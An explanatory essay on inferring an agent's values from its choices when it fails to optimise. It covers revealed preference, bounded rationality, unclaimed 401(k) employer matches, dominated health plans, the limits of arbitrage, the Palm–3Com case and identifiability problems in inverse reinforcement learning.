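# Bounded rationality and missed arbitrage: inferring what an agent values when it does not optimise

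## Inferring preferences from choices: the basic ideas

Revealed preference is the method of inferring what an agent prefers from what it chooses. An agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. If a shopper takes an apple when she could have had a pear at the same price, an economist infers that she prefers the apple. Economists use such inferences to predict demand and to judge whether a policy leaves people better off. Computer scientists use a version of the method to estimate the goals behind a series of actions.

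The method requires an assumption about how well the agent pursues what it wants, usually that it does so perfectly. This assumption can mislead when an agent leaves free money unclaimed. For example, an employee might fail to collect $507 a year from her employer, even though doing so has no apparent drawback. An analyst who assumes that she optimises perfectly must conclude either that money does not matter to her or that collecting it has a hidden drawback that at least offsets the gain. But she may never have heard of the offer, or she may have been putting off the form for months. These explanations imply very different things about what she wants, yet they can look the same from outside. An analyst who stops assuming that the agent optimises must therefore work out what the missed gain shows about its values, and what further evidence would distinguish the explanations.

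### Samuelson's proposal

The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced the method in 1938 to get around a problem with the idea of utility. Earlier economists had thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure that people try to increase, but nobody could measure it. Samuelson complained in the 1938 article that explanations of behaviour based on utility had become circular. He described the circularity in his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (Samuelson, 1970). Austrian economists insisted that people maximise their utility. When challenged to say what utility was, they replied that people would not have behaved as they did unless it maximised their satisfaction. Samuelson remarked that if utility is removed from this argument, all that remains is that people do what they do.

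He started instead from things an observer can record, namely prices and purchases. Hands, in *The Road to Rationalization*, an outline history of consumer theory, gives the core idea as a demand for consistency: someone who chooses A when B is available will choose B only when A is not available. Real purchases can violate this demand, which is what gives it content. Suppose a shopper buys only bread and cheese:

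| | Price of bread | Price of cheese | What she buys | What she pays | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 bread, 4 cheese | $10 | $8 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 bread, 2 cheese | $10 | $8 |

Suppose a shopper buys one basket of food in week 1, when she could have bought a second basket instead with $2 to spare. In week 2 she buys the second basket, when she could have bought the first with $2 to spare. If she prefers more food to less, no fixed ranking of baskets is consistent with both choices. Together they violate the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference.

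The Weak Axiom compares situations two at a time, so it can miss a contradiction that runs through a longer chain of choices. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed the Strong Axiom, which rules out such contradictions in chains of any length. Beck (2024) explains in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that this result made the theory of choices and the older theory of preferences equivalent in what they imply about demand, and that Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct a utility function from a finite set of observed choices. Economists now estimate such functions from observed choices and use them to predict other choices. Beck observes that revealed preference theory was meant to rid economics of utility but ended up providing the tools for deriving it.

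Samuelson's aim was fairly narrow. He wanted to know what observable facts would refute the hypothesis that a consumer maximises anything at all. Purchases that pass his test could have come from a maximiser with some fixed ranking. The test doesn't establish whether that ranking is also what the consumer wants, which is the question that arises when an agent leaves $507 unclaimed.

### What a utility function is

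A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the foundations of economics, gives the example of Jill, who writes down foods on lined paper, with better ones on higher lines and two foods on the same line if she is indifferent between them. Any set of numbers that rises with the lines is a utility function for Jill, so for three lines, 1, 2 and 3 work as well as 1, 7 and 100. Utility in this sense only marks a food's place on her list, and is not a feeling or something Jill seeks more of.

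The list exists only if her preferences are complete, so that she can compare any two foods, and transitive, so that if she prefers cherries to blueberries and blueberries to strawberries, she prefers cherries to strawberries.

When outcomes are uncertain, economists usually assume that the agent maximises expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The gaps between utilities then matter as well as their order. For someone whose utility equals the number of euros gained, an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 has an expected utility of 5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected utility falls to zero.

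### A choice model and its inversion

A ranking does not produce an action by itself, so the same chapter lists a separate assumption that agents choose whatever ranks highest among the alternatives they believe are open to them. Choices therefore depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Beck repeats an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi paste, believing it is avocado cream. An observer who infers that Sam likes spoonfuls of wasabi will predict her later choices badly.

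Inferring a preference from a choice therefore takes two steps. The analyst first adopts a choice model, a rule for how an agent with given preferences will behave, and then works out which preferences would have led to the observed behaviour under that rule. In the perfect-optimiser model, for example, the agent always picks the available option that ranks highest by its own utility function. This leads to the familiar conclusion that the agent likes the chosen option at least as much as every option it passed over. A different choice model can lead to a different conclusion from the same choice.

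Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, make this point with several small cases. Someone receives the files of two job candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order and picks A. If he always takes the top file and ignores its contents, his choice reflects only the alphabetical order, and the natural inference that he thinks A is the better candidate is unfounded. In a more extreme case, a person has clear desires but, through some fault in his "operating system", acts so as to get as little of what he wants as possible. His choices are consistent and would pass every test that Samuelson and Houthakker devised, but a utility function fitted to them would rank his options in the reverse of his true order. The case is far-fetched, but it shows that consistent behaviour does not confirm the choice model.

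Their hotel example shows that an unusual choice model can still be informative. An option is dominated if another available option is better in some respect and worse in none. If only stars and price matter, a four-star room at $90 dominates a three-star room at $100. Suppose a traveller first strikes out every dominated hotel and then picks among the rest by some complicated rule. He chooses the Station (three stars, $100) over the Grand (five stars, $200), but when the Park (four stars, $90) is added to the list, he chooses the Grand. No single ranking puts the Station both above and below the Grand, so the perfect-optimiser model cannot explain his choices. The strike-out model can. Under that model, he must regard the Station as dominated by the Park, because adding the Park made him abandon the Station even though he did not choose the Park. Rubinstein and Salant conclude that each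 choice procedure needs its own rule of deduction.

Some economists would reject the idea that a choice can misrepresent a preference. On the view Beck calls behaviourism, a preference in economics is only a pattern in choices. Its defenders, including Thoma, point out that economists who hold this view don't have to guess at psychological processes and can apply the theory whatever those processes are. Beck replies that economists could have the same freedom if they treated preferences as mental states and defined them by their function, without asking what they consist of. He also repeats the familiar objection that if preferences are choices, "she ordered the falafel because she preferred it" means only that she ordered it because she ordered it. The dispute is still open, but it affects how missed gains can be interpreted. On the strict behaviourist view the employee cannot fail to choose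 what she prefers, so anyone who thinks she might be making a mistake is already using "preference" in the wider sense.

### Arbitrage and the money pump

An arbitrage is a set of trades or transfers that yields a sure gain with no net outlay. Suppose a dealer sees a silver coin on sale for $10 at one counter while a buyer at the next counter is offering $12 for it. She buys and sells at once, the sale pays for the purchase, and she keeps $2. If she had to hold the coin overnight, the trade would be a gamble rather than an arbitrage, because the price might fall.

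Most choices reveal tastes, and preferring pears to apples is not a mistake. An arbitrage is different because the dealer need only prefer more money to less to want it. If the trade has no fee and takes no effort, not taking it is a dominated option, since it leaves her $2 poorer and otherwise no different. A missed arbitrage is therefore unusually hard for the perfect-optimiser model to explain.

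A money pump also involves sure amounts of money, but unlike a missed arbitrage, it exploits an agent whose preferences run in a circle. Suppose Jack prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, each strongly enough to pay $1 for the item he prefers. He starts with z and pays to swap it for y, then pays to swap y for x, then pays to swap x for z. He wanted to make every trade, but he ends up with z again and is $3 poorer. No utility function can represent Jack's preferences, because no assignment of numbers can rank x above y, y above z, and z above x. An agent that misses an arbitrage loses nothing it already had, and its ranking of outcomes may be consistent. If it made a mistake, the mistake could be anywhere between its ranking and its action.

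In either case, an analyst can save the assumption of rationality by redescribing the options. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* shows that Jack's preferences are no longer circular if "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" are treated as two separate options. But the requirement of transitivity then no longer rules anything out. To limit such redescription, the philosopher John Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The dealer's case needs the same kind of limit, because an analyst could always redescribe the dealer's $2 as "$2 plus the indignity of haggling".

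### Bounded rationality

In the 1950s, Herbert Simon objected to the kind of agent that economists assumed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes that agent as having complete information about its options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the means to solve an optimisation problem that is usually very hard. Simon used the example of chess, where a player would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe to find the best move by exact calculation, yet people still play. He wanted a theory that fitted the information and computing capacity of real organisms. He called it bounded rationality, a term that covers decision-making limited by information, attention, time, self-control or computing power.

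Herbert Simon's best-known alternative to optimising is satisficing. The agent sets a threshold for what is good enough, considers the options in turn, and takes the first one that meets it. Suppose a customer wants a phone plan for under $30 a month and works down a list of three otherwise identical plans, priced in order at $35, $28 and $22. She takes the $28 plan. Under the perfect-optimiser model, she prefers it to the $22 plan, so it must have some merit worth at least $6 a month that the analyst cannot see. Under satisficing, her choice shows that $28 was good enough and $35 was not, but it shows nothing about the $22 plan, which she never reached. The analyst needs to know the order of the list to draw this conclusion, and Rubinstein and Salant argue that economists should use such information whenever they can observe it.

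Many economists who accept that agents have limits still assume that they maximise utility net of the costs of searching and thinking, or at least behave as if they did. On that view, the customer stopped because further search was not worth the trouble. Simon thought this left out what most needed explaining: how the agent searches and what makes it stop. The disagreement affects the inference because an analyst who can add a search cost of any size can fit almost any missed gain, while one who has to specify a search procedure can check it against how the agent actually looked.

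### Likelihood and prior

Choice models that allow for mistakes rarely give certainty, so the analyst has to work with probabilities. The prior is the probability the analyst gives to an explanation before seeing the behaviour. The likelihood is the probability of that behaviour if the explanation is true.

Suppose a commuter walks past a $5 note on the pavement. Before seeing this, the analyst thought that 2 per cent of commuters do not care about $5. Of those, 90 per cent would walk past the note. Of the commuters who do care, 10 per cent would walk past because they would not see it. Among 1,000 commuters, then, 18 of the 20 who do not care would walk past, and so would 98 of the 980 who do. The chance that this commuter is indifferent is therefore 18 in 116, or about 16 per cent. That is about eight times the analyst's initial estimate, but it is still more likely that he did not see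 the note.

The choice model determines the likelihoods. If the analyst had assumed that anyone who wants $5 always picks it up, the 10 per cent would have been zero, and the analyst would have concluded with certainty that the commuter was indifferent.

### From single choices to sequences of actions

In reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, a programmer supplies a reward function and a program learns which actions collect the most reward over time. The reward function serves as a utility function. Inverse reinforcement learning instead estimates a reward function from observed sequences of actions.

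A courier could cross a bridge and arrive in 15 minutes, but she drives around the river in 25. If she is a perfect optimiser, she wants to avoid something about the bridge, perhaps a toll or the height, at least as much as she wants to save ten minutes. If she has not heard that the bridge reopened last week, her route is no evidence of this. As before, the inference depends on the choice model. Sequences of actions are harder to interpret because a step may make sense only in view of what comes after it. The courier may, for example, spend her first five minutes driving away from her destination to reach the ring road. To interpret that step, the analyst needs to know where each action leads and how far ahead she plans. The unclaimed $507 also comes from a sequence, since the employee leaves about $19.50 behind in each of the year's 26 pay periods.

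## Checking that the agent really passed up free money

An unclaimed gain is puzzling only if the agent could have claimed it for less than it was worth. Before inferring anything about her values, the analyst has to show that the gain was certain, that it was open to her in particular, and that it exceeded the cost of collecting it. This means checking for six obstacles: risk, access, liquidity (whether she would have to tie up cash she needs), fees, tax and time.

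Household decisions rarely pass all six checks, because an outsider cannot see everything a household knows or wants. The employee's $507 is an exception. It comes from *$100 Bills on the Sidewalk* (Choi, Laibson and Madrian, 2011), a study of American retirement accounts.

### The employer match

A 401(k) is a retirement account that American employers offer their staff. Workers pay into it from their wages, usually before income tax. Many employers match these contributions, adding a fixed amount for every dollar a worker pays in until her contributions reach a threshold, such as 6 per cent of her pay.

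Workers sometimes have good reason to miss the match. Those who withdraw money before the age of 59½ face a 10 per cent federal tax penalty, so a 35-year-old who expects to need the cash may sensibly keep it out of the account. Choi and colleagues therefore looked at employees over 59½ at seven companies where they could withdraw money for any reason, without penalty, while still employed. These employees had also vested in the match, meaning they had worked at the company long enough to keep the employer's money if they left.

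Such an employee can contribute up to the threshold, collect the match, and then withdraw her own contribution. She has as much money outside the account as before and more inside it, so contributing less than the threshold is a dominated option. Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2005), in the working-paper version of *$100 Bills on the Sidewalk*, point out that contributing and withdrawing may not be her best savings plan. It is still better than contributing less than the threshold, whether she wants to spend the money now or keep it for later. The analyst can therefore identify the loss without knowing how patient she is or when she means to retire.

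### Six possible obstacles

Risk is the easiest explanation to rule out here, because the plan's rules fix the size of the match and the employee gains it as soon as she contributes. How she then invests the money is a separate decision.

Access depends mainly on vesting. Three of the seven companies gave employees no claim to the match until they had worked there for five years, three increased the employee's share gradually, and one let employees keep all of it from the start. Someone who expects to leave before she vests gains nothing from the match. Almost all the employees over 59½ had fully vested by the start of 1998, the year of the data. For the rest, the 2005 version counts only the vested part of the missed match. Suppose an employer matches contributions dollar for dollar up to 5 per cent of pay, and an employee contributes 2 per cent, so she misses a match worth 3 per cent of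 her pay. If her vested share rises from zero to 20 per cent halfway through the year, the calculation counts none of the loss in the first half and a fifth of it in the second, or 0.3 per cent of her annual pay. This probably understates her loss, since she may well stay long enough to keep the rest.

Liquidity is a more serious concern, because the employee has to part with her contribution before she can withdraw it. Of the four companies that stated how long withdrawals took, three sent a cheque within a week and the fourth took two to three weeks. An employee with no savings might have to borrow in the meantime. Choi and colleagues calculated the cost for someone who earns $50,000, contributes 6 per cent of it, and withdraws the money only once every three months. If she borrows on a credit card at 15 per cent interest, she pays about $14 a quarter. If she uses savings that would otherwise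 have earned 5 per cent, she loses less than $3. The companies charged no penalty for withdrawals, so these financing costs are the main expense.

Tax makes little difference in most cases. The employee pays no income tax on her contribution until she withdraws it. If she contributes and withdraws the money in the same year, she owes the same tax as if she had taken it as wages. She also pays tax on the match when she withdraws it, which reduces the gain but does not remove it. The exception is an employee who already has after-tax savings in her account. Three of the companies required her to withdraw those savings first, and she might have preferred to keep them for a year when her tax rate was higher.

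Choi and colleagues accept that the time and effort of contributing and withdrawing could also, in principle, cancel the gain, but they argue that both are minimal. Employees at all seven companies could request a withdrawal by calling a toll-free number, and survey respondents did not think such transactions took long. The researchers therefore subtracted nothing for time when they calculated the losses. That is reasonable for a loss of several hundred dollars, but less convincing for someone who contributes just under the threshold and misses out on $10 a year, since a few phone calls might well not be worth $10 to her.

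### What the employees missed

At the average firm, 36 per cent of the eligible employees over 59½ passed up some of the employer match. Their losses averaged 1.6 per cent of annual pay, or $507.

The 2005 version covers 5,045 such employees at seven companies. The share who contributed too little ranged from 20 to 60 per cent, depending on the company. Their average loss was $160 a year at the company with the least generous match and $782 at the company with the most generous one. The largest single loss was $7,596, or 6 per cent of that worker's salary. Average time with the employer ranged from about 6 to 22 years across the companies, so most of these people had had plenty of time to learn the rules.

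Choi and colleagues then tested whether employees would claim the money once somebody explained it to them. They ran a survey at one of the companies with Hewitt Associates, the benefits administrator that had supplied their data. They told a randomly selected group about the match money they were missing and explained that contributing up to the threshold would not cut off access to their cash. They did not tell a control group. They had records of contributions at the company from the beginning of August and November 2004.

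The explanation had little effect. Among employees who completed the survey, it raised contributions by 0.67 per cent of income, a statistically insignificant increase that could plausibly be due to chance. In the 2005 version, the difference between the informed group and the control group was only a tenth of a percentage point. These results do not rule out an effect, but they suggest that lack of information was not the only obstacle. In the survey, employees who missed part of the match were also more likely to put off other profitable actions.

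### The worked case

The employee in the worked case is a stylised figure based on these averages. She is 61, is fully vested, and earns $33,800 a year, or $1,300 in each of 26 pay periods. Her employer adds 50 cents for every dollar she contributes, on contributions up to 3 per cent of her pay. She contributes nothing, although $39 per pay period would get her the full match of $19.50.

| Per pay period, before tax | Contributes nothing | Contributes $39 and later withdraws it |
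|---|---|---|
| Wages she receives | $1,300 | $1,261 |
| Her own money withdrawn from the account | $0 | $39 |
| Total she receives | $1,300 | $1,300 |
| Employer's money left in the account | $0 | $19.50 |

Over the year she misses out on $507, or 1.5 per cent of her pay, which is close to the average in the study. If she withdrew her contributions once a quarter and borrowed on a credit card at 15 per cent to cover the gap, she would pay about $19 a year in interest and still come out $488 ahead.

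She would have to value her time very highly for the effort of claiming the match to cancel out the rest of the gain. She earns about $16.25 an hour for a 40-hour week. At that rate, claiming the match would be worthwhile unless it took 30 hours a year or more. If it took three hours, including the initial form and four phone calls, she would earn about $163 an hour by claiming it.

Even if the small effect in the survey was real, it would not solve her problem. Raising her contributions by 0.67 per cent of income would mean paying in about $226 more a year. Her employer would add $113, and she would still miss $394.

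### Dominated health plans

Health insurance offers a similar test, although the amount an employee will spend on treatment is uncertain. American health plans usually charge a premium, which she pays whether or not she falls ill, and have a deductible, which is the amount she must spend on treatment before the insurance contributes. Suppose two plans are identical except that one has a $500 deductible and a premium of $1,800 a year, while the other has a $1,000 deductible and a premium of $1,100. The first plan can save her at most $500 on treatment, but its premium is $700 higher. She therefore loses between $200 and $700 by choosing it, depending on how much treatment she needs, so she is certain to be better off with the second plan.

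Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017), in *Choose to Lose*, studied 23,894 employees at an American firm that offered health plans differing only in premiums and cost sharing. Nearly every plan with a lower deductible was dominated by an otherwise identical plan with a higher one. Most employees chose a dominated plan, and their excess spending equalled 24 per cent of their premiums.

Other firms often have similar prices. In *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, Liu and Sydnor (2022) compared high-deductible and low-deductible plans across many employers. They estimated that the high-deductible plan was financially better at roughly half of the firms across a wide range of health needs, with expected savings typically above $500 a year. They suggest that this can happen without any intention to trap employees, because the average cost of covering people differs greatly between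 the two kinds of plan and employers may simply pass that difference on in their premiums.

Liquidity problems are harder to rule out for the health plans than for the 401(k). The high-deductible plan saves an employee a little on each premium, but it could leave her with a $1,000 bill in January. If she has no savings and cannot borrow, she might choose the low-deductible plan even though she knows it will cost her more over the year. An analyst would need to know something about her bank balance before calling the choice a mistake.

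*Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) studies both kinds of missed gain in the same people, the staff of a large public university, using administrative records from 2014 to 2017 and an extensive survey. Researchers can use such data to check whether employees who choose dominated health plans also miss the employer match.

### When a price gap is not free money

Many apparent arbitrages in financial markets fail the checks. Shleifer and Vishny (1997) argue in *The Limits of Arbitrage* that almost all real arbitrage requires capital and that most of it is risky. They illustrate this with futures contracts, agreements to trade something at a later date for a price fixed now. Suppose a contract for German government bonds sells for 240,000 marks in London, while an identical one sells for 245,000 marks in Frankfurt. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt seems certain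 to make 5,000 marks, since the two contracts will be worth the same on the delivery date.

She first has to deposit 6,500 marks with the two exchanges. If both prices then move to 242,500, she collects 2,500 marks from each exchange and gets her deposits back. But the Frankfurt price might rise to 250,000 before the gap closes, and the exchange would then demand 5,000 marks from her immediately. She can wait and still make her profit if she has the money, but otherwise she has to close her position at a loss. Without ample cash, she is therefore taking a gamble rather than an arbitrage. Real contracts add further risks, because the London and Frankfurt versions differ in trading hours, settlement dates and delivery terms.

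The problem is worse for professionals who trade with other people's money. Their clients often do not understand the strategy and see only that it has lost money. They may decide that the trader is less skilled than they thought and withdraw their funds, just when the wider gap has made the trade more attractive. Shleifer and Vishny consider this a reasonable response from clients who cannot distinguish bad luck from poor judgement. A trader who expects withdrawals will take a smaller position from the start. An observer who knew only the two prices might conclude that she cared little about profit, when she was protecting herself against running out of money.

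A famous case from the technology boom shows how hard it can be to tell whether a price gap is real. In March 2000 the network equipment company 3Com sold the public about 5 per cent of Palm, its handheld computer subsidiary. It planned to distribute the rest to its own shareholders later that year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share should therefore have been worth at least 1.5 times as much as a Palm share. But on the first day Palm closed at about $95 and 3Com at $81.81. Taken at face value, these prices implied that the rest of 3Com, a profitable business with more than $1 billion in cash, was worth minus $22 billion. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, newspapers pointed out the discrepancy the next day, yet it lasted for months.

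The obvious trade was to buy one 3Com share and sell 1.5 Palm shares short, which means borrowing them, selling them and returning them later. This would have brought in about $143 and cost about $82, leaving $61. The trader could then have used the Palm shares she received from 3Com to replace the ones she had borrowed. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, regard the prices as a blatant error. They say it persisted because the overpriced shares were difficult and expensive to borrow.

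Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024) report in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles* that borrowing Palm shares cost about 25 per cent of their value a year between 10 April and 9 May, and about 50 per cent after that. If Palm's price had stayed at $95 and the trader had needed the shares for nine months, she would have paid about $27 at the lower rate or $53 at the higher one, out of a gain of $61. She also could not be sure that 3Com would hand over the shares, because its board could delay or cancel the distribution, which also depended on a favourable tax ruling. Cherkes and colleagues cite an earlier study in which prices failed to converge in 30 per cent of 84 similar cases. They conclude that the trade was not an arbitrage and that the market had priced the two companies sensibly.

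Lamont and Thaler disagree about the pricing, but on either account a trader who left the $61 alone had good reason to. This is less clear for investors who already owned Palm shares, because they could have sold them and bought 3Com without borrowing any shares. Lamont and Thaler think that those who did not were irrational or badly informed, or had unusual preferences. Cherkes and colleagues reply that owners could earn the high borrowing fees by lending out their shares. They accept that investors who held Palm without lending it remain a puzzle, but argue that even this was rational for anyone pessimistic enough about the distribution going ahead.

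## What a perfect-optimiser model infers from a missed arbitrage

The employee could have had $507 more this year for very little money or effort, but she did not take it. If she is a perfect optimiser, she did not prefer any other available outcome to the one she got. The analyst therefore has to find a utility function that ranks her year without the match at least as high as the same year with it.

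### The contradiction and the ways out

In the simplest version, claiming the match costs nothing and she cares only about her wealth. Let w stand for her wealth without the match, G for the gain of $507, and u for her utility function. The analyst begins with four assumptions:

- She always picks the available option that ranks highest by u.
- Only wealth affects u.
- u rises with wealth.
- Both w and w + G are open to her.

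She ends up with w. If she optimises and could have had either amount, u(w) must be at least as high as u(w + G). But if u rises with wealth, u(w + G) is higher than u(w), so at least one of the assumptions is false. The checks on the match support the assumption that she could have had either amount. An analyst who still assumes she optimises must accept either that more wealth does not raise her utility or that something besides wealth affects it.

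The conclusion that she does not value wealth applies only to the two amounts she chose between. She might want money badly until she has w and have no use for any more. To conclude that she never values money, the analyst must also assume that every dollar is worth the same to her, say a units of utility. Then 507 × a cannot be more than zero, so she is either indifferent to money or dislikes it.

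It is less drastic to suppose that something besides wealth affects her utility. The analyst can write it as the value of her wealth minus the cost of what she does to get it:

u = v(wealth) − c(action)

Not claiming is then optimal if

v(w) − c(not claiming) ≥ v(w + G) − c(claiming)

which rearranges to

c(claiming) − c(not claiming) ≥ v(w + G) − v(w)

The right-hand side is what the extra money is worth to her, which is $507 if the analyst measures everything in dollars. The left-hand side is how much more burdensome she finds claiming than not claiming. It could be large because claiming carries a hidden burden equivalent to at least $507, or because she enjoys leaving the money alone and would give up $507 to keep doing so. Her choice depends only on the difference between the two burdens, so the analyst cannot tell from it whether she dreads paperwork or likes inaction.

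Part of the cost is visible. She might pay $19 in credit card interest and spend three hours on the form and phone calls, worth about $49 at her hourly wage. That leaves a hidden cost of at least $439 a year, though $60,000 would fit her behaviour just as well. If she bears the hidden cost only once, when she fills in the form, she has to weigh it against all the years of matching she would receive. If she plans to work until she is 65, she would receive four years of matching, worth $2,028, and a perfect optimiser who still avoids the form must dislike it by nearly that much.

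The analyst's conclusion depends on what the analyst has already ruled out. The analyst can conclude that she does not value the extra wealth only if nothing else about claiming it could matter to her. The analyst can conclude that claiming costs her at least $507 if the analyst assumes that she values money and sets no limit on the cost. An analyst who rules out neither indifference to money nor a burden of claiming can conclude only that the burden, whatever it is, matters to her at least as much as the money does.

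### An arbitrage without a limit

The employer stops matching at 3 per cent of her pay, so a large enough cost can always explain her choice. This would not be true if she could repeat the arbitrage as often as she liked.

Pennock and Wellman (1997), in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, study traders who buy and sell securities that pay $1 if some event happens. Suppose one security pays $1 if the home team wins a match, and another pays $1 if the visitors lose. These are the same event, but the first security sells for 70 cents and the second for 30. A trader who sells one of the first and buys one of the second keeps 40 cents, because the second security pays her whatever she later owes on the first.

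If she stops after ten such pairs, she has made $4.00 when she could have made $4.40. A perfect optimiser would stop there only if she did not want the next 40 cents. A fixed cost does not explain this, because enough pairs would recover it. Even if opening a trading account cost her $1 million, she would be ahead after a little over 2.5 million pairs. A charge of 40 cents or more on every pair would explain why she stopped, but then the trade would not have been an arbitrage.

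For a trader who values wealth, no number of pairs is the best choice, because one more would always be better. The perfect-optimiser model therefore makes no prediction about what she will do, and nothing she does could fit the hypothesis that she always wants more money. Even if she made ten million trades, the analyst would have to infer that she had no use for another 40 cents.

Pennock and Wellman describe her utility as rising "without bound", which is slightly loose for the utility function they mostly use, −e^(−cy), where y is her wealth and c measures her aversion to risk. This function approaches zero as she grows richer but never reaches it. She still has no best choice, because each extra pair raises her utility a little. But her utility at zero wealth is −1, so a burden that lowered it by one unit would outweigh any fortune. An analyst could use such a burden to explain why she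 never trades, but its dollar cost would be infinite, because no sum of money would compensate her for it.

Prices like these cannot last in a market of optimisers because, as Pennock and Wellman point out, traders would demand infinite quantities and supply could not equal demand. The unlimited case is still a useful test of the model, because an analyst cannot explain the missed arbitrage by assuming a hidden cost.

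### The rest of her record

The employee also goes to work for about $16.25 an hour. If money meant nothing to her, the analyst would have to suppose that she works for pleasure, in which case a pay cut should not bother her.

A hidden cost avoids that problem, but the analyst has to keep adding tastes to explain her choices. She accepts $16.25 for an hour of work and turns down about $163 an hour for claiming the match, so an hour of claiming must be at least ten times as unpleasant to her as an hour at her job. If her job consists of filling in forms, the dislike must be specific to retirement forms. If she also spends an hour on the paperwork for a $30 washing machine rebate, the analyst must add that rebate forms do not bother her. Each new taste fits the choice that prompted it, but the analyst had no reason to expect it beforehand, and it predicts little about her other choices.

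The analyst could instead suppose that the value of a dollar varies with where it comes from. *Revealed cardinal preference* (Sákovics, 2013) shows how much seemingly irrational behaviour this kind of freedom allows. A shopper buys good B when it costs $3 and good A costs $1, but switches to A when the price of B falls to $2 and A still costs $1. Her purchases pass the standard test of revealed preference despite looking irrational, because she might have had less than $2 to spend the second time.

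Sákovics drops the budget and assumes that she puts a value on each dollar she spends. Her first purchase then shows that B is worth at least $2 more to her than A, and her second shows that it is worth at most $1 more. These contradict each other unless a dollar was worth at least twice as much to her on the second occasion. Sákovics argues that a dollar's value to her should stay roughly the same over a short period, because an extra dollar is worth what she could do with it over the rest of her life. He would allow it to vary by about 20 per cent, to cover the cost of borrowing on a credit card for a year.

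The employee would need far more leeway than that. To collect $507 from her employer, she would give up about $68 in interest and time, with her time valued at her wage. If she is optimising and has no hidden cost, she values a dollar of match money at no more than about 13 cents of her wages. Yet she is over 59½, so she can withdraw the match money and spend it on the same things as her wages.

### A reward of zero

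The conclusion that she does not care about money has a more general form in inverse reinforcement learning. If an agent's reward function gives zero to every outcome, its total reward is zero whatever it does, so every possible behaviour is optimal, including the one the analyst observed. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell with noticing this first. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still gives the all-zero reward as an example of why inverse reinforcement learning has no unique answer.

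A reward of zero fits everything because it rules nothing out. If the employee had claimed the match, it would have fitted that too.

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) suggests choosing, from the many reward functions that fit, one that separates the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives. This rules out the all-zero reward, under which all behaviours tie. The rule is sensible if the agent really is optimising. Applied to the employee, though, it would favour a reward function under which not claiming is much better than claiming. The analyst would go from thinking that she is indifferent to the match to thinking that she prefers to do without it.

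### Why more of the same data does not help

She misses the match in all 26 pay periods, which makes a series of unrelated slips unlikely. But an employee would also miss all 26 if she had a hidden cost of $20 per pay period, if she did not care about money and left things as they were when indifferent, or if she had never heard of the match. Each of these explanations makes another missed payment almost certain, so seeing her miss more of them would hardly change the explanations' relative probabilities.

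Putting the agent in new situations helps in some ways, but it can't rule out a reward of zero. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers an observer who watches the agent behave in a sequence of environments. A reward of zero fits whatever the observer sees, because an agent with nothing at stake may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent that wants something. The paper therefore requires a method to recover the reward function only if the agent's true reward is not constant, and accepts any answer otherwise. This is reasonable, but it means the observer assumes from the start that the agent wants something.

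More observations alone would not resolve the difficulty. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about an agent's optimal behaviour does not determine its reward function.

Beliefs add a further ambiguity. *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences*, an online essay, describes a hand of poker in which Alice must either call Bob's bet, so that both players show their cards, or fold. She calls if she wants to win money and thinks her hand is better than his, but also if she wants to lose money and thinks her hand is worse. Her choice is optimal in both cases, so an observer who sees her call learns something about the combination of her beliefs and desires but nothing about either alone. According to the essay, watching her play other hands or asking her what she wants may not resolve the ambiguity. Mindermann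 and Armstrong show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem is harder still when the observer also does not know how rational the agent is.

### The one-boxer and the losing player

The same inference goes wrong in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice. An agent can take box A alone or take both A and B. Box B always contains $1,000. Box A contains $1 million if a very reliable predictor predicted that the agent would take only A, and otherwise it is empty. The predictor acts before the agent chooses, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking A alone, whatever A contains.

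Some people would still take only A, because those who do usually leave with $1 million. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take only A receive $990,000 on average, and people who take both boxes receive $11,000.

The online essay *Problems integrating decision theory and inverse reinforcement learning* considers a simple learning program that assumes agents look only at what their action causes, given what is already in the boxes. To this program, a one-boxer appears to have passed up a free $1,000, so it infers that she would rather not have the money.

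The conclusion changes if she can also take nothing. She prefers box A to nothing, so the program can no longer infer that she wants as little money as possible. It still cannot infer that she wants as much as possible, because its assumptions imply that she would then have taken both boxes. It has to infer that she wants the money in box A but not the money in the other box, a preference as strange as the employee's.

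The essay considers whether the program could learn how the agent reasons as well as what she wants. That would help but is hard to do, and a program that assumed everyone reasoned like a one-boxer would misread people who take both boxes. Observing many other choices would help only if situations like Newcomb's problem were rare. A commenter on the essay points out that the difficulty is more general. For example, people tend to underestimate how long their work will take, and a program that did not know this would infer that they enjoy missing deadlines.

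Philosophers disagree about whether the one-boxer is making a mistake. The inference fails either way, because the program is wrong about how she chooses.

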